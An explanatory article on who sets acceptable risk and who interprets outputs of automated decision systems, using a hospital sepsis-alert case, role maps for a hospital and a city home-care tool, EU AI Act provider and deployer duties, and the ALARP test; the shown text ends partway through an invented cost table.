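# Human roles in governing automated decisions: who sets acceptable risk and who interprets the outputs

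## Background: the decisions, the people and what accountability means

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or gives an official or clinician a score, class or recommendation to use in making one. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients who may be deteriorating, and public agencies use them to rank cases, check claims and calculate benefits. People still decide how much error to tolerate, what a result means for the person it concerns, who may depart from it, and who is accountable for the consequences. Researchers in public administration, risk analysis, medicine and law study these questions, and "accountability" has a slightly different meaning in each field.

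A case reported in *AI enters the exam room* (Scientific American, 2026) illustrates most of the difficulties. An elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure arrived by ambulance at the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. Following protocol, the charge nurse, who runs the shift, told another nurse, Adam Hart, to take the patient's vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and he warned that the usual volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

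The story rests largely on Hart's own account, and *Incident 1374* in the AI Incident Database records it as something a nurse "reportedly described". The published account does not identify who chose the alert's cut-off, the score at which the system flags a patient. It might have been the company that sold the software, a committee of doctors, or a technician who left the default setting alone. It is also unclear whether Hart had any authority to ignore the alert or was just lucky that a physician was within earshot. If Hart had given in and the patient had been harmed, those who had to answer for it might have included him, the charge nurse, whoever wrote the protocol, whoever chose the cut-off, and the hospital itself.

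### The system and its output

An output is whatever a system returns for one case, such as the flag on Hart's screen, a score, a class, a recommendation or a text. An override is a decision by an authorised person that replaces the output in one case. By Hart's account, the physician's order was an override, but Hart's own refusal may have been only an objection, because he may not have had the authority to replace the output.

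Usually one organisation, the provider, develops an automated system or puts it on the market, and another, the deployer, uses it in its own work. Their views of the system can differ. Many American hospitals adopted a sepsis model from the health software company Epic, and according to Scientific American, later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than advertised. Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes, and that a second version performs better still. A hospital that has bought such a model has to check how well it works on its own patients, because marketing material cannot settle the dispute.

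Some automated decision systems are learned models, which derive their scoring from past cases. Others run fixed rules that people wrote down, such as flagging every patient whose temperature, heart rate and breathing rate all pass listed limits, or reducing a benefit by a set amount for each unit of income. The two go wrong in different ways. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) contrasts payroll tax software, which has trouble with legal language that keeps changing and differs between jurisdictions, with self-driving cars, whose behaviour their own engineers cannot always predict. An expert in the law can in principle point to the line that is wrong in a set of fixed rules, but a learned model may have no such line. Questions about roles still arise for both, because somebody chose the limits in the fixed rule or the cut-off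 on the learned score, and a nurse who disagrees with the flag is in the same position either way.

Information governance is the set of rules and offices through which an organisation controls how it collects, keeps, uses, shares and discloses information. It determines whether a record of the dialysis reaches the alert, and whether anyone can later reconstruct what the screen showed and who saw it.

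### What accountability means

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrower meaning that an observer could check against the facts. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman can often get results without the power to punish, but he insisted that consequences must be possible, since otherwise there is only a non-committal supply of information.

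The definition excludes several things that are often mistaken for accountability. A hospital that publishes its alert's error rates is being transparent, which helps any forum that chooses to examine them, but no particular forum has to. Asking nurses and patients for their views before a purchase is participation, and writing a protocol is control. Accountability comes after the conduct, although people who expect to face questions often adjust what they do beforehand.

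The political scientist Staffan Lindberg objected that defining accountability in terms of actors and forums blurs the difference between it and other limits on an actor's power. In his own definition, as Cranefield and Oren (2026) summarise it in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, one party gives another authority over some matter but keeps the right to demand a justification and to impose a sanction if none is given. This fits a hospital and its employees well, but it fits a court or a disciplinary tribunal less well, because neither gave Hart his task as his employer did. Bovens says explicitly that forums of this kind need not be the actor's principals. The broader actor-and-forum definition is more useful for identifying everyone who can demand an explanation about a piece of software, though Lindberg's has the merit of drawing attention to whoever delegated the decision.

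Accountability is also distinct from causal responsibility, legal liability and professional duty. Causal responsibility concerns what contributed to the outcome. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example from the public administration scholar Melvin Dubnick, in which a bus passenger who leaves an empty seat between two strangers may be responsible for their marriage, but nobody will ask him to account for it. If Hart's patient had been harmed, the alert would have been one of the causes, but it could not be held accountable because it cannot justify its conduct or face consequences. Legal liability means that a rule imposes a penalty or a duty to compensate; a hospital may have to pay for an employee's mistake without its managers ever explaining the cut-off. Professional duty binds nurses and doctors before anything has gone wrong, whether or not anyone later asks them to explain their actions,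 and Hart was acting on it when he refused.

Hart's case meets every element of Bovens's definition. He has a superior, an employer and a profession, each of which can require an explanation, question it, judge it and impose consequences on him. The first element is already missing for the person who chose the cut-off, because nobody outside the hospital can say who that actor is, let alone which forum they face. The hospital falls in between. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the hospital could not comment on a specific case and that it regards AI as a tool that supports its teams' judgement. Journalists can be a forum in Bovens's sense, but the hospital had no obligation to this one and did not explain its conduct. This doesn't prove evasion, since hospitals have good reasons to keep quiet about patients, and an internal review may have taken place. Still, the visible accountability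 in this story sits almost entirely with Hart.

Bovens calls one of the difficulties here the problem of many eyes: people may have to answer to several forums that apply different standards. He distinguishes at least five kinds of forum: political (voters, parliaments, ministers), legal (courts), administrative (auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen), professional (peers and their tribunals) and social (clients, interest groups, the public at large). If Hart had started the fluids, he would have satisfied a manager checking compliance with the protocol, but he might not have satisfied a tribunal asking what a competent nurse does for a patient on dialysis.

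The other is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that an outsider cannot tell who did what. Bovens describes four ways round it. A forum can hold the organisation to account, start with the person at the top, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each individual by their actual contribution. He considers the last the most morally defensible, and medical tribunals work that way. But a forum can judge individual contributions only if someone recorded them, and such records tend to be missing for an alert's settings.

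### Five groups

The people around an automated decision system fall into five groups: domain experts, managers, regulators, auditors and the people affected. Domain experts, such as clinicians, care assessors and caseworkers, have professional knowledge of the cases. The table gives the typical position of each group.

| Group | Knows | Controls | Stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | The case at hand, including much that never enters the record | The reading of an output and, where the rules allow, the override | Professional standing, a job, sometimes a licence |
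| Managers | Budgets, staffing, contracts, the flow of cases | Purchases, protocols, training, often the cut-off | Money, reputation, their own posts |
| Regulators | The law, and patterns across many organisations | Binding requirements and penalties | Public confidence and political support |
| Auditors | Records, and how far practice departs from them | What they examine and report, seldom the remedy | Independence and credibility |
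| Affected people | Their own history and circumstances | Little beyond consent, complaint and appeal | Health, income, liberty |

Real institutions are less tidy than this. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers a question. That supports the first row, but domain experts don't share a single view. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, recalled staffing his team with doctors and no nurses until the chief nursing officer objected. The regulators' row may also overstate what regulators do. According to the same article, health-care AI in the United States, unlike drugs, has no single gatekeeper, so hospitals often have to validate tools themselves, which leaves part of a regulator's job to a manager who is less independent of the purchase.

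Auditors depend on other people both before and after an audit. Bovens observes that audit offices can expose mismanagement but usually have to leave enforcement to a parliament or a minister. Albiston and colleagues describe "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation's practices do not match its public claims or its audit reports.

### Why acceptable risk is partly a judgement about values

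Every alert will miss some patients and flag others needlessly. The risk that remains after protective measures is the residual risk, and risk acceptance is the recorded decision that an organisation may run that risk. *Acceptable Risk* (1981), by Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and three co-authors, explains why statisticians cannot calculate the acceptable level. The book's argument had already appeared in their study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980).

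They start from the premise that nobody accepts a risk in isolation. People choose between alternatives, and the choice depends on which alternatives they consider, what they believe and what they value. So there is no all-purpose number for acceptable risk. For a sepsis alert, a technical team can estimate how many more cases a lower cut-off would catch and how many more false alarms it would bring. The estimate does not determine how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case. An intensive care nurse in California told Scientific American that staff must leave other high-risk patients to check each alert from his hospital's central monitoring team, and he estimated that roughly half of those alerts are false. The Indianapolis Business Journal, in *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, reported that some systems flag a bowel movement as an emergency.

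Fischhoff and colleagues compare three broad methods for making such choices. Professional judgement leaves the solution to technical experts. Bootstrapping uses past practice as the guide, so a ward might require only that the alert miss no more cases than its staff used to. Formal analysis models the problem, puts values on the outcomes and calculates the best option. They found that none of the three is infallible, and concluded that choosing between them is political and carries a message about "who should rule and what should matter".

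An obvious response is to have experts supply the facts and managers or the public supply the values. Fischhoff and colleagues encourage people to try this, and say that debates become much clearer when they do. They also warn that a clean separation is often impossible, because values shape which facts people look for, and the definition of the problem may decide the matter before anyone measures anything. Nurses in New York made a similar point when they told the City Council that hospitals were spending on AI while wards were short of staff. If the only options considered are two cut-offs, hiring more nurses will never be identified as the safer choice. Fischhoff and colleagues add that even the best experts may understand a new hazard incompletely, and that non-experts may have information the experts lack.

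*Acceptable Risk* deals mainly with technological hazards, though the publisher's description extends its analysis to new medical treatments and criminal justice programmes. A clinical alert is easier to revise than a reactor because its errors affect one patient at a time and its settings can be changed with little effort, but people must still decide what level of risk is acceptable.

### Systems that people trust, challenge or constrain

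Sometimes staff trust the system and act on its outputs as they come. That can be good for patients. The American Medical Association, in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, described a study of an alert called TREWS: where clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours, the median time to a first antibiotic order was nearly two hours shorter, after adjustment for the patients' presentation and severity. (Prompt confirmation may also be a mark of a well-run ward, so the alert need not deserve all the credit.)

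Trust also typically fails in two ways, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc examine in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In automation bias, people follow a system's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. In selective adherence, they follow an output when it fits their prior beliefs or stereotypes and ignore it when it does not. People can also trust a system too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even where the evidence clearly favours the algorithm. The paper also cites a finding that social accountability reduces automation bias. This effect probably depends largely on which mistakes the forum punishes. If a nurse expects trouble for ignoring a correct alert but none for following a wrong one, she has a strong incentive to follow every alert.

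In other cases someone challenges the system. The challenge may come from staff, as with Hart, or from the affected person. An affected person's challenge to an output, or to a decision based on it, is called contestation. It then matters who holds the decision right, which is the recognised authority to settle the question.

Someone with that authority can also constrain the system in advance, by narrowing its use, moving the cut-off, requiring a second opinion or switching it off. But a rule can instead constrain the staff and leave the output in force. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Nurses vs. AI*, relayed one such case, the 2023 account of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center. She was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because it didn't account for her patient's leukaemia. She needed a physician's approval to override it and said she could face discipline if she was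 wrong, so she drew the blood. This was not automation bias, since she never believed the alert. With another product, BioButton, a chest sensor that sends alerts about vital signs, UC Davis ran a trial alongside its existing monitors, found no clear advantage in the alerts and decided not to adopt it.

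## Listing the decisions and naming an owner for each

Somebody at UC Davis had the authority to reject the BioButton after a trial, while Melissa Beebe needed a physician's approval to override a single sepsis alert. A hospital can find such differences before they affect a patient by drawing up a role map, which lists every decision about a system, from purchase to withdrawal, and who has the right to make it.

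### Drawing up the map

The first step is to list the decisions people make about a system. These include setting its purpose and prohibited uses, choosing its data, and picking the target variable, which is the measurable quantity the system predicts or scores in place of the thing people care about. The choice of target variable is easy to overlook. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a widely used American algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. This happened because its developers had it predict health-care costs as a stand-in for need, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients.

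Accepting the risk and setting the cut-off need separate entries, because the hospital may decide to accept some missed cases long before anyone works out which score should trigger a call. Once the system is running, people have to read its outputs, override it in single cases, suspend it for everyone if it goes wrong, handle complaints and commission audits. The list should also include withdrawing the system. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises organisations to decide in advance where they will keep a retired system and its past predictions, since investigators may want them later.

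Each decision then gets four entries: who decides, whom the decider must consult, who does the work, and who checks. Project managers use a similar grid, the RACI chart (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed). The role map has a checker instead of RACI's informed person, because someone who is only told about a decision has no duty to look for mistakes in it.

The "decides" column should hold one name wherever possible. Loy (2026), in *Closing the Ownership Gap in AI-Era Information Management*, tells organisations to assign a person to each model, "not a team". Loy works for a technology vendor and draws more on experience than evidence, but the advice is sensible for decisions that must be made quickly. It works less well for choices about values, such as how much home care a city provides. An elected committee may be the right body to make that choice, and the map should then name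 the committee and the official who must bring the question to it.

It helps to test the map on a hard case before anyone signs it. One could use the case of Adam Hart's patient, at three in the morning, when the alert has fired and the nurse thinks the protocol will harm her. The map is unfinished if the people in the room cannot say who makes the next decision.

### Four tests of an owner

A name in a box is only useful if the person can do the job. Four tests help.

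The owner has to understand the decision well enough to defend it. NIST suggests that organisations record who is ultimately responsible for a system's decisions and whether that person knows its intended uses and limitations. A medical director, for example, should know which kinds of patients a model was never tested on, but doesn't need to understand how it learns.

The owner also needs authority over the system's use. NIST asks whether the person who receives a concern about a system can "modify, limit, or stop" its use. If the owner has to ask someone else to do this, that person is the real owner and belongs on the map.

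Owners need time for their decisions. If a ward lead must review forty overrides a week at ten minutes each, the reviews will take nearly seven hours, and they will become a formality unless someone takes that much other work away. An owner of the cut-off who has no time for it will probably leave the default setting unchanged.

The person who decides should not benefit from a particular answer. NIST recommends separating the management of development from the management of testing. It describes arrangements in which testers report to a risk function or directly to executives, partly to counter groupthink and the reluctance to abandon something already paid for. No hospital employee is fully independent of the hospital, so the test is whether the person stands to gain from the specific decision, for example because their bonus depends on the launch or their budget shrinks when awards grow.

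The people who know a system best are usually those who built or bought it, so they are often not independent. The four columns let a developer do the work, or be someone the decider must consult, without owning the decision.

### A hospital deterioration alert

The first example is a hypothetical NHS hospital in England. It has bought a machine-learning model that scores ward patients every hour for their risk of needing intensive care or dying within a day. Nurses see an alert when the score passes the cut-off.

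| Decision | Decides | Must be consulted | Does the work | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and purchase | Medical director | Chief nurse, ward staff, patient panel | Procurement team | Board quality committee |
| Data | Chief clinical information officer | Caldicott guardian, vendor | Software engineers | Data protection officer |
| Target variable | Critical-care lead, who accepts or refuses the vendor's choice | Ward nurses, statistician | Vendor's developers | Outside clinical reviewer |
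| Risk acceptance | Medical director, within the board's limits | Chief nurse, patient panel | Clinical safety officer | Board quality committee |
| Cut-off | Critical-care lead | Ward managers, emergency response team | Data analyst | Clinical safety officer |
| Reading an alert | Nurse caring for the patient | Patient or family, doctor on call | The same nurse | Monthly peer review |
| Override | The same nurse, until a doctor has seen the patient | Doctor on call | The same nurse, who records the reason | Monthly peer review |
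| Suspension | Senior doctor on duty, at any hour | Response team | IT operations | Medical director, next working day |
| Complaints | Head of patient experience | Patient, treating team | Complaints officer | Ombudsman, if the patient goes further |
| Audit | Chair of the audit committee | Chief nurse, on scope | Internal auditors | External reviewer |
| Withdrawal | Medical director | Ward managers, records manager | IT operations | Board quality committee |

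The target variable is the awkward row because the vendor chose it years ago, and the hospital can only accept it or buy something else. That choice is still a decision. A model trained to predict transfers to intensive care, for example, may have learned partly from which patients doctors at another hospital chose to transfer, so someone with clinical knowledge should review the target variable before the hospital signs the contract.

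The medical director appears in several rows, so the time test is urgent. The director also both buys the alert and accepts its risk. A small hospital might have no better option, but this arrangement weakens independence, so the board committee has to do real checking.

### A home-care needs assessment

In the second example, a city in the European Union uses software with fixed rules. A care assessor visits a resident and answers sixty questions about washing, eating, moving and memory. The software adds up points and places the resident in one of eight bands, each with a set number of hours of help per week.

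| Decision | Decides | Must be consulted | Does the work | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Director of social services | Assessors, disabled residents' groups | Policy staff | Council's care committee |
| Data (the questions) | Head of assessment | Residents, data protection officer | Form designers | Panel of assessors from another district |
| Target variable (what counts as need) | Council's care committee | Occupational therapists, residents | Policy staff | City legal office |
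| Risk acceptance | Council's care committee | Residents' groups, director of finance | Policy staff | City auditor |
| Cut-offs between bands | Council's care committee, in public | Assessors, residents' groups, director of finance | Policy staff | City auditor |
| Turning the rules into code | Head of assessment | City legal office | Contractor's programmers | Independent tester |
| Reading a result | Care assessor | Resident, family, family doctor | Care assessor | Senior assessor, by sample |
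| Override | Senior assessor | Resident, care assessor | Care assessor, who writes the reasons | Head of assessment |
| Suspension | Director of social services | Head of assessment | IT department | Council's care committee |
| Complaints and appeals | Panel outside the department | Resident, care assessor | Appeals clerk | Court |
| Audit | City auditor | Residents' groups, on scope | Audit staff | Council |
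| Withdrawal | Director of social services | Residents with current awards, records manager | IT department | Council's care committee |

The row for turning a written rule into code has no counterpart in the hospital. Programmers have to settle questions that the rule leaves open, such as whether a resident who can wash on good days counts as able to wash. If nobody else decides, a programmer will. The map therefore lists an owner for the coding who knows the cases and a tester who didn't write the program.

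The director of finance must be consulted on the cut-offs but does not set them, because lower bands save money in the director's budget and the independence test concerns that kind of gain. The care committee also answers for the budget, so it has some conflict of interest too, but it votes in public and residents can vote it out. If a learned model replaced the points system, most of the table could stay the same, but the city would need people who can judge how the model was trained.

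### Where information governance fits

Information-governance offices existed long before these systems, and it is tempting to hand them the whole subject. Their remits are narrower than that.

Under European and British data protection law, public authorities must appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the handling of personal data and monitors compliance. The employer may not instruct the officer on how to perform these tasks, and the officer may not hold other duties that create a conflict of interest. An officer who chose the alert's data would be checking their own decision, so the officer belongs under "consulted" and "checks", never under "decides".

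A records manager decides how long the hospital keeps its records and how it disposes of them. The record of an alert should include the score, the cut-off in force that day, the software version and the nurse's reason for any override. If the retention period ends before a patient complains, the complaints officer will have no record to review.

NHS organisations also have two roles of their own, the Caldicott guardian and the senior information risk owner. The Caldicott guardian is a senior person who protects the confidentiality of health and care information and advises on its proper use. The role is named after Dame Fiona Caldicott, who chaired a 1997 review of patient information. The senior information risk owner is a board member or senior executive who answers for risks to the organisation's information, such as a leak or the loss of a database. Despite the title, this person usually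 has neither the knowledge nor the mandate to accept a clinical risk, such as the alert missing a deteriorating patient. The hospital's table therefore leaves the information risk owner out of risk acceptance, though that person would own the risk of the vendor losing patients' records.

### Frameworks that prescribe roles

Several frameworks tell organisations to assign roles, in varying detail. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework covers this under "Govern", and the accompanying playbook lists positions whose duties a policy should define, from the board to procurement, testing and audit. NIST wants executives to take responsibility for risk decisions, state how much risk they will tolerate, and delegate the power and resources to manage it. It also wants organisations to distinguish people who use a system from people who oversee it, and to set proficiency standards for both.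 NIST is revising the framework, so the details may change.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. Top management must assign and communicate responsibilities, designated managers must approve the remaining risks, and the organisation must audit itself. Unlike NIST's framework, the standard supports certification, in which an outside body checks whether the organisation meets the requirements. A certificate is evidence that a hospital has a process for assigning owners, but much weaker evidence that the critical-care lead is the right owner for the cut-off.

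The Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model, revised in 2020, is mainly about independence. Operating units run the work and own its risks, a risk or compliance function advises and challenges them, and internal audit examines both and reports to the governing body. In the hospital, the wards and the critical-care lead are the operating units, the clinical safety officer challenges them, and the internal auditors are independent of both. NIST accepts that the full arrangement may be impractical for a small organisation and suggests a culture of "effective challenge" instead, in which experts with enough standing to change a decision question it. A clinic with twelve staff may have to bring in an expert from a neighbouring clinic to do this.

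For American hospitals, the closest guidance is voluntary and was issued in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and academic group. It covers governance structures, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. It is more specific to hospitals than the general frameworks, but each hospital still has to decide who sets the cut-off and who may refuse an alert at night. None of the four replaces the map, though NIST is the most useful for compiling the list and the three lines model for filling in the "checks" column.

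### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes part of this division compulsory. The Act defines providers and deployers by what they do, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An organisation is a provider if it markets a system or puts it into service under its own name, even if someone else develops it. The invented city could therefore be both provider and deployer if a contractor writes the software and the city runs it as its own.

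For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 14 puts the design of human oversight on the provider. People must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret an output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The provider either builds in the means or specifies what the deployer has to arrange. Article 26 covers the deployer, which must follow the instructions for use and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it and report if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. (Experiments often find that overseers miss errors even when they have these powers.)

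Article 26 nearly meets three of the four tests, if "support" includes time. It does not require the overseer to be independent of the gains from the system, so a deployer could lawfully appoint someone whose budget benefits from the system's mistakes.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, includes access to essential services among these uses, and a home-care assessment would normally belong in that category. For AI in products under the safety laws of Annex I, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. This later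 date would usually apply to a deterioration alert sold in the EU if device law requires an outside body to assess it.

Medical devices stay in Section A of Annex I, where the AI Act applies alongside product law, while the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly. But by 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt rules specifying where product law already gives equal or better protection, and those rules may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for the products concerned. Because that range includes Article 14, the manufacturer's duty to design for oversight could shift towards device law. The hospital's duty to appoint competent overseers, set by Article 26, would stay in the AI Act. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed, in a separate revision of device law, moving medical devices to Section B. If legislators agree, most of the Act would no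 longer apply directly to them.

A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union extended this exemption to later units of the same type and model, so a private hospital could install an unchanged older alert in 2029 without these duties applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

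The city first has to determine whether its software counts as AI under the Act. The Act's definition covers systems that infer how to generate outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. The Omnibus lists expert and knowledge-based systems among the types of AI that outside assessors may handle, so some rule-based tools are covered, but a program that adds up sixty answers probably isn't. Either way, a resident whose hours are reduced needs the cut-offs to have an owner.

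The Omnibus also softened the general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. A hospital that did only this would not comply with Article 26, which requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent.

### How role maps fail

When several teams share ownership of a system, often none of them is responsible for it in practice. Loy describes security teams that check whether a model is safe from attack and governance teams that check whether its use is permitted, while nobody is responsible for whether its answers are right. His example is MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched in October 2023 to advise small businesses. Journalists found in March 2024 that it told employers they could keep their workers' tips, which is illegal. The city added a disclaimer and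 left it running. Loy concludes that nobody was accountable for accuracy. That is plausible, but the public facts fit equally well with an owner who knew about the errors and chose to keep the chatbot running.

Several maps can each be in order even though no one owns their combined result. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) works through a lending example.

 

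Suppose two groups of bank applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has thinner records, so each scoring component subtracts a larger margin for uncertainty from that group's scores. In an invented example, two people with an estimate of 70 end up at 65 and 55, and only the first passes a threshold of 60. Each component treats equal scores equally and passes its own check, yet the bank approves fewer people from the group with thin records. The same could happen in the city if one program sets the hours and another schedules the carers. The remedy is to add a row to the map for the joint outcome and name an owner for it.

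Other owners have a title but no power, much like Beebe with her alert. A medical director also lacks power over a model if the contract makes the hospital pay a penalty for switching it off, or if only the vendor's engineers can switch it off. The three-in-the-morning rehearsal usually reveals this quickly.

An owner may also lack information they need because the contract doesn't require the vendor to share it. The critical-care lead cannot judge a cut-off without error rates for patients like the hospital's own, and cannot tell that the model has changed if the vendor updates it without notice. NIST recommends policies on access to information about training data, assumptions and limitations, along with thorough testing of bought systems. The hospital should negotiate for these before signing, along with notice of updates, access to logs and the right to suspend use without penalty, because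 it has little to bargain with afterwards.

Even when every decision has a named owner, people can misunderstand what that owner is accountable for. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, reviewed 22 studies and analysed the rules for American hospitals. They separate four kinds of accountability that, in their view, people often conflate: legal liability for harm, the clinician's responsibility to review and act on outputs, the hospital's governance of purchasing and monitoring, and the vendor's obligations on accuracy, updates and transparency. In one of the studies, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it was unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases.

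Conteh and colleagues' distinction between the four is more convincing than their claim about how often people confuse them. They did not count how often this happens, and some of their examples are clinical studies that did not set out who would be responsible for harm. A trial of a sepsis model may leave that out because it was testing something else. They also write that 79% of all hospitals use predictive models from their record-system vendor, but elsewhere that only 65% use predictive models at all, so the 79% is probably a share of the hospitals that use them.

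They report that 58.1% of hospitals in a national sample monitored their systems after introducing them in 2024. At the rest, the "checks" column of a role map might name someone in every row even though nobody has looked at how the alert performs.

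## Deciding who may accept the remaining risk

The role maps for the hospital and the city each name someone who accepts the risk left over once the safeguards are in place. European law is less specific. Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system. The consolidated text of July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires the safeguards to bring the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system as a whole, to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". This requirement doesn't specify who makes that judgment or what level is acceptable.

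### The provider judges first

Other provisions of the Act indicate that the provider decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 16 makes providers responsible for meeting the requirements on high-risk systems. Article 9 covers only risks that can reasonably be reduced through the system's design or development or by supplying technical information, all of which the provider controls. Under Recital 65, which guides interpretation but is not binding, the provider should document and explain the measures it chose.

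*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) derives the resulting routine from the Commission's draft. The provider identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is, the provider records the decision and stops. Otherwise, it adds a safeguard and estimates the risk again. If no safeguard reduces the risk enough, the provider has to halt development and deployment. Schuett acknowledges that he infers this last step from the process, since Article 9 never states it. He takes his definition of acceptable risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, which defines it as the level of risk accepted in a given context, based on the current values of society. The definition rightly directs the provider to society's values, but doesn't explain how to find out what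 they are.

For most of the uses in the Act's Annex III, including decisions about public benefits, the provider itself checks that the system complies, and no outside body has to approve it before launch. National authorities can inspect the system afterwards and order corrections. The company that will earn money from the system is therefore the first to decide that its risks are acceptable, and may be the only one to do so for a long time.

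The deployer also learns less than the Commission intended. The 2021 draft required providers to communicate residual risks to the user, its word for the deployer, but the final article omits that sentence. A hospital now relies mainly on Article 13, which requires the instructions for use to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks. The critical-care lead might learn from them that a deterioration alert performs poorly when blood results arrive late. The provider need not disclose there that it considered a remedy and rejected it as too expensive.

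Public authorities review a system's risks after the provider has, because Article 27 of the AI Act requires them to assess the effects of most high-risk systems on fundamental rights before first use. Gill-Pedro (2025) argues in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* that this duty is a minimum and that authorities may examine a system more rigorously, whereas the Act fixes the provider's duties uniformly across the EU. On that reading, a city could refuse a residual risk that the provider had lawfully accepted.

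### Why "as far as possible" is hard to apply

The European Commission's draft AI Act would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue that this rule is unworkable. A developer can always add another precaution, such as another round of testing, so the duty has no stopping point unless developers can take cost into account.

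Their evidence comes from medical devices. The draft copied its wording from European device law but left out the definition, which requires only those risk reductions that don't worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The Commission had also read the phrase strictly in 2010, when it objected to ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, because the standard allowed manufacturers to consider cost. ISO then clarified that manufacturers could not take economic considerations into account in Europe. The industry group for the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep weighing costs, but to do so in a separate document.

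The consultants' advice is the most revealing part of this history, although it doesn't show how many manufacturers followed it. Companies kept making the judgement about cost, and some may have removed it from the file an assessor would read.

Where the law doesn't say how far risk must be reduced, "the state of the art" tends to become the standard, and in practice that can mean whatever the leading companies do. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point to Google, which announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept so as not to lose ground to OpenAI. They acknowledge that Google may have been too cautious before, but they object that it changed its standard for commercial reasons and that smaller firms may then take the new standard as good practice.

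One proposal is to judge risk management by reasonableness, as courts do in negligence cases. This means considering how likely and severe the harm would be, what a precaution costs, and how much it would make the activity less useful. Because these are value judgements, regulators with political legitimacy would also give guidance, and the people affected would have a say.

Judges already find this weighing difficult, and a provider doing it would have a financial interest in the answer. Fraser and Bello y Villarino respond to this objection by suggesting a test that favours caution and that safety managers already know.

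### ALARP, worked through on one alert

The "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test comes from British safety law. It requires an organisation to keep reducing a risk until the money, time or trouble needed for the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A measure is still compulsory if the burden only somewhat outweighs the benefit. In some fields, the greater the risk, the larger the disproportion risk managers require before a measure can be left out. British regulators also treat some risks as intolerable, whatever it would take to remove them.

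Suppose a hospital's deterioration alert sometimes misses patients because their blood results reach it late. The provider could take three further measures, and it values preventing one serious harm at £200,000. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Cost per year | Harms prevented per year | Value of the reduction | Plain cost-benefit test | ALARP | "As far as possible", ignoring cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
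| Warning on screen when results are old | £20,000 | 2 | £400,000 | Required | Required | Required |
| Live link to the hospital's laboratory | £300,000 | 1 | £200,000 | Not required | Required | Required |
| Duplicate system on separate hardware | £4 million | 0.1 | £20,000 | Not required | Not required | Required |

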